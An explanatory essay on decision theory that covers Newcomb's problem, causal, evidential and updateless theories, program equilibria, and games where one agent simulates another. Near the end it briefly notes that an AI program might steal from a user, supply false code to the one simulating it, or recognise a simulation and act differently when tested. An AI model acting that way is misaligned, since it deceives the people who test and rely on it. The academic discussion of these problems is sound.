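MacDermott and colleagues use a mechanised causal graph to show where the calculations differ. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for B's act, A's prediction and the payout, with arrows from the act and the prediction to the payout. The mechanised graph adds a node above each of these for the rule that governs it. The node above the act is B's policy, and the node above the prediction is A's way of making it. An arrow runs from B's policy to A's way of predicting, because A's accuracy comes from knowing something about that policy, but no arrow runs from the act to the prediction.

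Suppose that half of all choosers have a policy of taking one box. The average payout then depends on whether an observer merely sees the act, sets the act by hand, or sets the policy before A makes its prediction:

| | Chance that A predicted one box | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| Observer sees B take one box | 0.99 | \$990,000 |
| Observer sees B take both | 0.01 | \$11,000 |
| Somebody sets B's act to one box | 0.50 | \$500,000 |
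| Somebody sets B's act to both | 0.50 | \$501,000 |
| Somebody sets B's policy to one box | 0.99 | \$990,000 |
| Somebody sets B's policy to both | 0.01 | \$11,000 |

An experimenter could set the act by tossing a coin after A has filled the boxes and making B choose accordingly. The coin replaces B's policy as the cause of the act, so the act no longer gives information about the policy or the prediction. This works only if A couldn't foresee the coin toss. Setting the policy is more like retraining B a week earlier, when A can still take the new policy into account.

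What other agents know about an intervention can matter just as much in ordinary games. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives the example of a firm that can see whether a worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Suppose half of workers are lazy and the firm hires only graduates, so everyone gets a degree. An intervention then closes the universities, so nobody has a degree. If the firm doesn't know about the closure, it hires nobody and averages −0.5 per applicant. If it finds out in time to change its rule, it can hire everyone and average 0.5.

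### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under causal decision theory, B should choose the act with the best effects. B therefore uses the third and fourth rows of the table and takes both boxes. The best argument for this is that nothing B does now can move the money. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell B to take both, whether it was full or empty, and it seems odd to reject advice that B knows the friend would give either way.

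Under evidential decision theory, B should choose the act that would be the best news. B therefore uses the first two rows and takes one box. The best argument for the theory is that evidential choosers nearly always leave with a million and causal choosers almost never do. Philosophers know this argument by the title of a 1981 article by David Lewis, "Why Ain'cha Rich?"

Causal theorists answer that A has set out to reward irrationality, and that a rational person can't win a prize for being irrational. If B reasons causally, one box is usually already empty by the time B chooses, and taking only that box would mean giving up the \$1,000 in the other as well.

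Their main objection to the evidential theory is the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, everyone with it gets cancer, and nobody else does. If smoking is worth 10 to B and cancer −100, then on the evidential theory smoking has an expected value of −70 and abstaining has one of −20. So the theory seems to require B to give up something it enjoys to avoid bad news about its genes, even though giving it up can't change them.

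The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that the lesion can affect the choice only through B's beliefs and desires, and B knows what those are. Once B has noticed that it wants a cigarette, smoking one gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so it may as well smoke. This answers the objection to the evidential theory, but the same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if some hidden factor affects both A's prediction and B's desires, and Eells concluded that B should take both boxes. An evidential theorist who endorses both smoking and taking one box has to explain why self-knowledge removes the correlation in the first case but not in the second.

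### Twins and logical dependence

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, A and B play a single round, and both know that they run the same source code. Each can find out what the code does in this situation only by deciding. According to the causal theory, A should defect, as in any single-round prisoner's dilemma. Under the evidential theory, A should cooperate, because the two moves will match and, with the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 while mutual defection gives each player 1.

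The match needn't be perfect. If the moves agree with probability $m$, whichever move A makes, the evidential theory recommends cooperating when

$$3m > m + 5(1-m), \quad \text{that is, when } m > \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

An agent following a third theory, functional decision theory, also cooperates, but for a reason that sounds causal. It considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere that procedure runs. MacDermott and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways of intervening on A's policy. A physical intervention changes what the code compiles to only on A's machine. The shared code is then a common cause of both policies, so changing A's policy doesn't change B's. A logical intervention changes what the code compiles to everywhere, so B's policy changes with A's.

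The functional theory is attractive because an agent that follows it can take one box and cooperate with a twin without treating every correlation as a reason to act. But nobody can say exactly what a logical effect is. Two calculators that multiply 7 by 8 both show 56. We can easily imagine altering one display by hand, but it is much harder to say what else would be true if 7 times 8 were 57, because it couldn't be. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a serious gap. An agent can learn what the evidential theory requires by watching similar agents, and what the causal theory requires from a randomised trial, but they know of no experiment, even in principle, that would let it learn about logical effects.

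### Choosing as if before the evidence

A second unusual feature of functional decision theory appears when both boxes are transparent. A fills the second box if it predicts that B, on seeing the million, would take only that box. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, a B that sees the million should take both boxes, since its choice gives no new evidence about a prediction it can already see. But A will usually have foreseen this and left the second box empty, so agents who reason this way average \$11,000. An agent that had bound itself in advance to take only the second box whenever it was full would average \$990,010.

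Both theories would tell B to bind itself if it had the chance before the prediction. An updateless theory tells B to act as it would have wanted to bind itself, even if it never got the chance. It evaluates whole policies and doesn't revise the evaluation after seeing what is in the box. MacDermott and colleagues show that this feature is separate from the question of which dependences count, so they get six theories:

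| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | both | both | defect |
| Functional, but updating on what it sees | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

If B follows the updateless causal theory, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem because A's prediction depends physically on B's policy. B still defects against a twin, because the twin's policy does not depend physically on B's. So of the two problems, only the twin dilemma isolates logical dependence.

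The hardest part of an updateless theory to accept is that B must leave \$1,000 that it can see and could take without losing anything. Defenders reply that an agent willing to do this is much more likely to find the million there. MacDermott and colleagues think the updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for the functional one. It gives the same answers in all three problems and needs only ordinary correlations. They know of disagreements between the two only in problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

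### Spohn's early decision

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that even causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but came to see the complaint that the problem rewards irrationality as self-pitying.

He approaches the matter through Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers B \$10,000 if, at midnight tonight, B intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make B feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check the intention, and the payment depends only on the scan. By noon the scan will be over, so B will have no reason to drink. B can foresee this, so it seems B can't form the intention.

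Spohn answers by separating the decision from the act. The decision is the state of mind, with all its beliefs and desires, that produces the act, and it can have other effects too. If B decides before midnight to drink, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink therefore has better effects than deciding not to, since \$10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. In Spohn's sense, deciding includes refusing to reopen the question at noon, so B hasn't yet decided if it expects to reconsider.

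Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If B's decision causes both the prediction and the act, B should decide to take one box, and then do it. This differs from the evidential theory because Spohn counts a correlation only if the decision itself is the common cause. He would still smoke in the lesion problem, where the common cause is a gene. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, he would advise against having the desire.

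Spohn's account requires B's decision to come before the prediction. The toxin puzzle meets this condition because the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem B may hear about the boxes only after A has filled them. Spohn replies that B may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this by thinking it through. People similarly hold beliefs they have never considered, such as that no polar bears live in Africa. He concedes that the idea sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. His argument also requires a real causal path from B's decision to the prediction, so it gives no obvious reason to cooperate to twins who merely run the same code and have no such path between them.

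### Which theory is better to have?

The argument from riches compares people who already follow different theories, but it doesn't show what would happen to someone who switched. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) suggests comparing theories by intervention, where a policy-maker chooses which theory a whole population will follow, perhaps through education, to get the highest average payoff.

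Let $x$ be the small sum and $z$ the large one. If everybody follows the causal theory, they take both boxes and average $x + z(1 - P_C)$, where $P_C$ is the chance that A predicts both. If everybody follows the evidential theory and A is accurate enough for it to recommend one box, they average $z(1 - P_E)$. The causal theory does better when

$$P_C - P_E < \frac{x}{z}.$$

The left side is the causal effect of the decision theory on the prediction. With the usual sums, $x/z$ is 0.001, so the evidential theory does better if teaching it makes A more than 0.1 percentage points less likely to predict both boxes.

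A's accuracy doesn't determine how large that effect is. Suppose A predicts from age, sex and schooling alone, and is usually right because people with certain backgrounds tend to reason in certain ways. Changing how people reason would not change their backgrounds, so it would not change the predictions either. The effect is then zero, and following the causal theory earns \$1,000 more. If A instead reads eye movements or brain activity that would change along with a person's reasoning, the effect could be as high as 0.98, in which case following the evidential theory would earn \$979,000 more on average.

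Sjölander also proves that if agents have correct beliefs and their decision theory affects them only through the acts it recommends, the causal theory is never worse than the evidential one. This result does not cover Newcomb's problem when A responds to the theory itself. His analysis turns part of a philosophical dispute into a factual question about how A makes its predictions. A causal theorist can accept this analysis and still take both boxes, arguing that the best theory to teach people before the prediction may not recommend the best act after it.

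### Programs that read each other

When A and B are programs with access to each other's code, much of this dispute disappears. Suppose two people each submit a program for one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. If one person submits a different program, the other person's program reads different code and may act differently. This is an ordinary physical effect, so someone using causal decision theory takes it into account when choosing what to submit. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither person could gain by submitting a different one.

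The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Researchers have discovered it independently several times since the 1980s. If both people submit it, each gets 3. If only one person does, the program defects and the other person gets at most 1.

The two programs cooperate only if their code matches exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment in the code, which doesn't change how the program runs but is enough to make the two defect. People who write their programs independently are unlikely to produce the same text. Looser checks of the text have other problems. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's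 code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Running the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what the other program does, however its author wrote it:

1. With a small probability $e$, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one, and copy its move.

Suppose both players submit this program. A runs B, which may run A, which may run B again, until one of the runs cooperates without running the other program. Every run above it copies that move, so A always cooperates, and B does too for the same reason. If $e$ were zero, the chain would never end and neither program could predict the other.

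Each run has a chance $e$ of being the last, so the average chain is $1/e$ runs long. With $e = 0.05$, that is 20 runs, counting the first. About six chains in a thousand are longer than 100 runs.

If B always defects, A still cooperates with probability $e$. B's expected payoff is

$$5e + 1 \times (1 - e) = 1 + 4e,$$

which is 1.2 when $e = 0.05$. Always defecting pays less than the 3 that B would get by cooperating as long as $e$ is below one half. A subtler B could defect only some of the time. With the payoffs used here, that gains nothing if $e$ is at most one third. If $e$ is 0.4, a B that cooperates five times in six averages about 3.02, slightly more than full cooperation. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of two thirds, because there the reward for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5.

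Like tit-for-tat, the program starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. But the game has only one real round, and the earlier rounds take place inside the simulation. B can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input both times.

The same point applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose A makes its prediction by running a copy of B, and B can't tell whether it is the copy. If B is the copy, its taking one box causes A to put the million in the opaque box. So if B is a causal decision theorist and cares about what the real B wins, it should take one box when the chance that it is the copy is above about 0.1%. This reasoning doesn't apply if A instead predicts from B's schooling.

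Simulation is harder with three players. If each program runs both of the others, then with $e = 0.05$ every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one other player at random isn't always enough. In its example, player 1 is supposed to punish whichever of the other two defects. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may only have been punishing player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

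To solve this problem, the programs all share a list of random numbers. The position of the first number below $e$ determines how many imaginary rounds to simulate. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it runs, so they simulate fewer rounds and the process must end. The programs can then support any achievable set of payoffs in which every player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't support all of these outcomes, though they can still secure cooperation in the three-player example.

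### Proving what the other program will do

A program can also search for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. The program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two copies play each other, this looks circular, because each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

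Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circularity. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. Let $P$ be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. By definition, the program cooperates if $P$ is provable, which makes $P$ true. The theorem therefore implies that $P$ is provable, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

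No program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, so a real program has to stop searching eventually. Andrew Critch showed that the method still works if the program considers only proofs up to a large fixed length, such as a million characters.

Oesterheld proved that the simulating program and several proof-based programs all cooperate with one another. One of the proof-based programs is designed to exploit opponents that cooperate unconditionally, so it first checks that its opponent would defect against a defector. The check has to be relaxed slightly, to require only that the opponent would usually defect, because the simulating program occasionally cooperates in its first step. The simulating program makes no such check, so it cooperates even with unconditional cooperators, which it could have exploited.

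Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible, whereas anyone with the code can run the network.

### When simulation has a price

Running another agent takes time and money, and often only one side can do it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study an A that can pay to learn exactly what B will do. A has \$100,000 in savings, and B is a company whose AI program offers to manage the money. With payoffs in thousands of dollars, the game is this:

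| | B's program is honest | B's program steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A trusts B** | A gets 25, B gets 25 | A gets −100, B gets 150 |
| **A walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, A always walks away in equilibrium, because B would steal if A trusted it. Now let A pay 7 to test the program first. There is a new equilibrium in which B is dishonest 7% of the time. A tests the program five times in six and trusts it blindly the rest of the time. Two conditions give these numbers:

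- A must be indifferent between testing and blind trust. Testing costs 7 and avoids a loss of 100 whenever B is dishonest, so B must be dishonest with probability $7/100$.
- B must be indifferent between honesty, which pays 25, and theft, which pays 150 if A trusts blindly and nothing if A tests. So A must trust blindly with probability $25/150 = 1/6$.

In the new equilibrium, A averages 16.25 and B averages 25, whereas both got nothing before. The old equilibrium, in which A expects theft and walks away without testing, still exists. In the new one, B is dishonest with probability $c/100$ when the test costs $c$, so a cheaper test makes B more honest but doesn't make A test more often. If the test costs more than 20, the new equilibrium disappears.

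Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulating B is easy enough for A, an equilibrium that is better for both becomes possible whenever lack of trust in B is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games, simulation can do harm. In one of their examples, A and B could start a business together, and B would then protect the profits with a four-letter password. If A can easily simulate B's choice of password, A will steal the money. B foresees this and refuses to go into business, which leaves both worse off.

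Even free and voluntary simulation can hurt the one who uses it. In another of their games, B chooses left or right and A chooses up or down:

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes up** | A gets 0, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| **A goes down** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

B prefers left whatever A does, so without simulation B goes left, A goes down, and A gets 2. If B expects A to simulate it and respond, B will go right, because A's best response is then up, which gives B 2 instead of 1 and leaves A with 1. A's perfect prediction lets B commit to going right, and A gives in, much as a well-informed A gave in to the extortioner in an earlier section.

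These results assume that simulation is perfectly accurate, including the outcome of any coin B tosses. They also assume that B can't tell a simulation from the real interaction, and that the program A simulates is the one A later deals with. Kovařík and colleagues warn that B might supply false code or change it afterwards, and that more capable AI systems may be better at recognising a simulation.

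### Agents that never meet

The twins in the prisoner's dilemma don't need to communicate to cooperate. Some theorists go further and claim that agents who will never interact at all can cooperate, each helping the other because it expects the other to reason the same way. Douglas Hofstadter made a related argument in *Scientific American* in the 1980s under the name "superrationality". Oesterheld told Filan that the argument is hard to apply to people, because even brothers can rarely judge how alike they are. Copies of a computer program are common, and it is easier to establish that they are alike.

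The game in that interview shows how much likeness the argument needs. Each player either keeps \$1 or gives the other \$3. Suppose A and B are so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them, but each can somehow do something that the other values. If A's giving makes it more likely, as a matter of evidence, that B gives too, and the increase in probability is $\Delta$, A should give when

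$$3\Delta > 1.$$

If the only link between A and B is the chance that B is an exact copy of A, as it was for the embedded agents, A needs to give that a probability above one third. For a causal theorist, no probability is high enough, because A's choice has no effect on B.

Simulation doesn't avoid this disagreement. In a program game, B reads A's actual code, so changing the code changes what B reads. If A and B never met, each would have to work out the other's code independently, and changing A's program wouldn't change B's reconstruction of it. The only dependence left would be the logical one between A's program and an accurate copy of it elsewhere, which the causal theory doesn't count.

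Simulation is also difficult in practice, because A would have to simulate a B that is itself working out what A is like and simulating it. The small chance of stopping at each step keeps the chain finite for two players, but with many possible partners the number of simulations can explode, as it does with three players in a program game. The proof-based programs avoid these nested simulations by reasoning about the other agent in the abstract, but A must still know B's decision procedure well enough to prove something about it.

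If A and B never meet, A has no history of B's behaviour to test its model against, so it would never find out if B had defected, reasoned differently or never existed.
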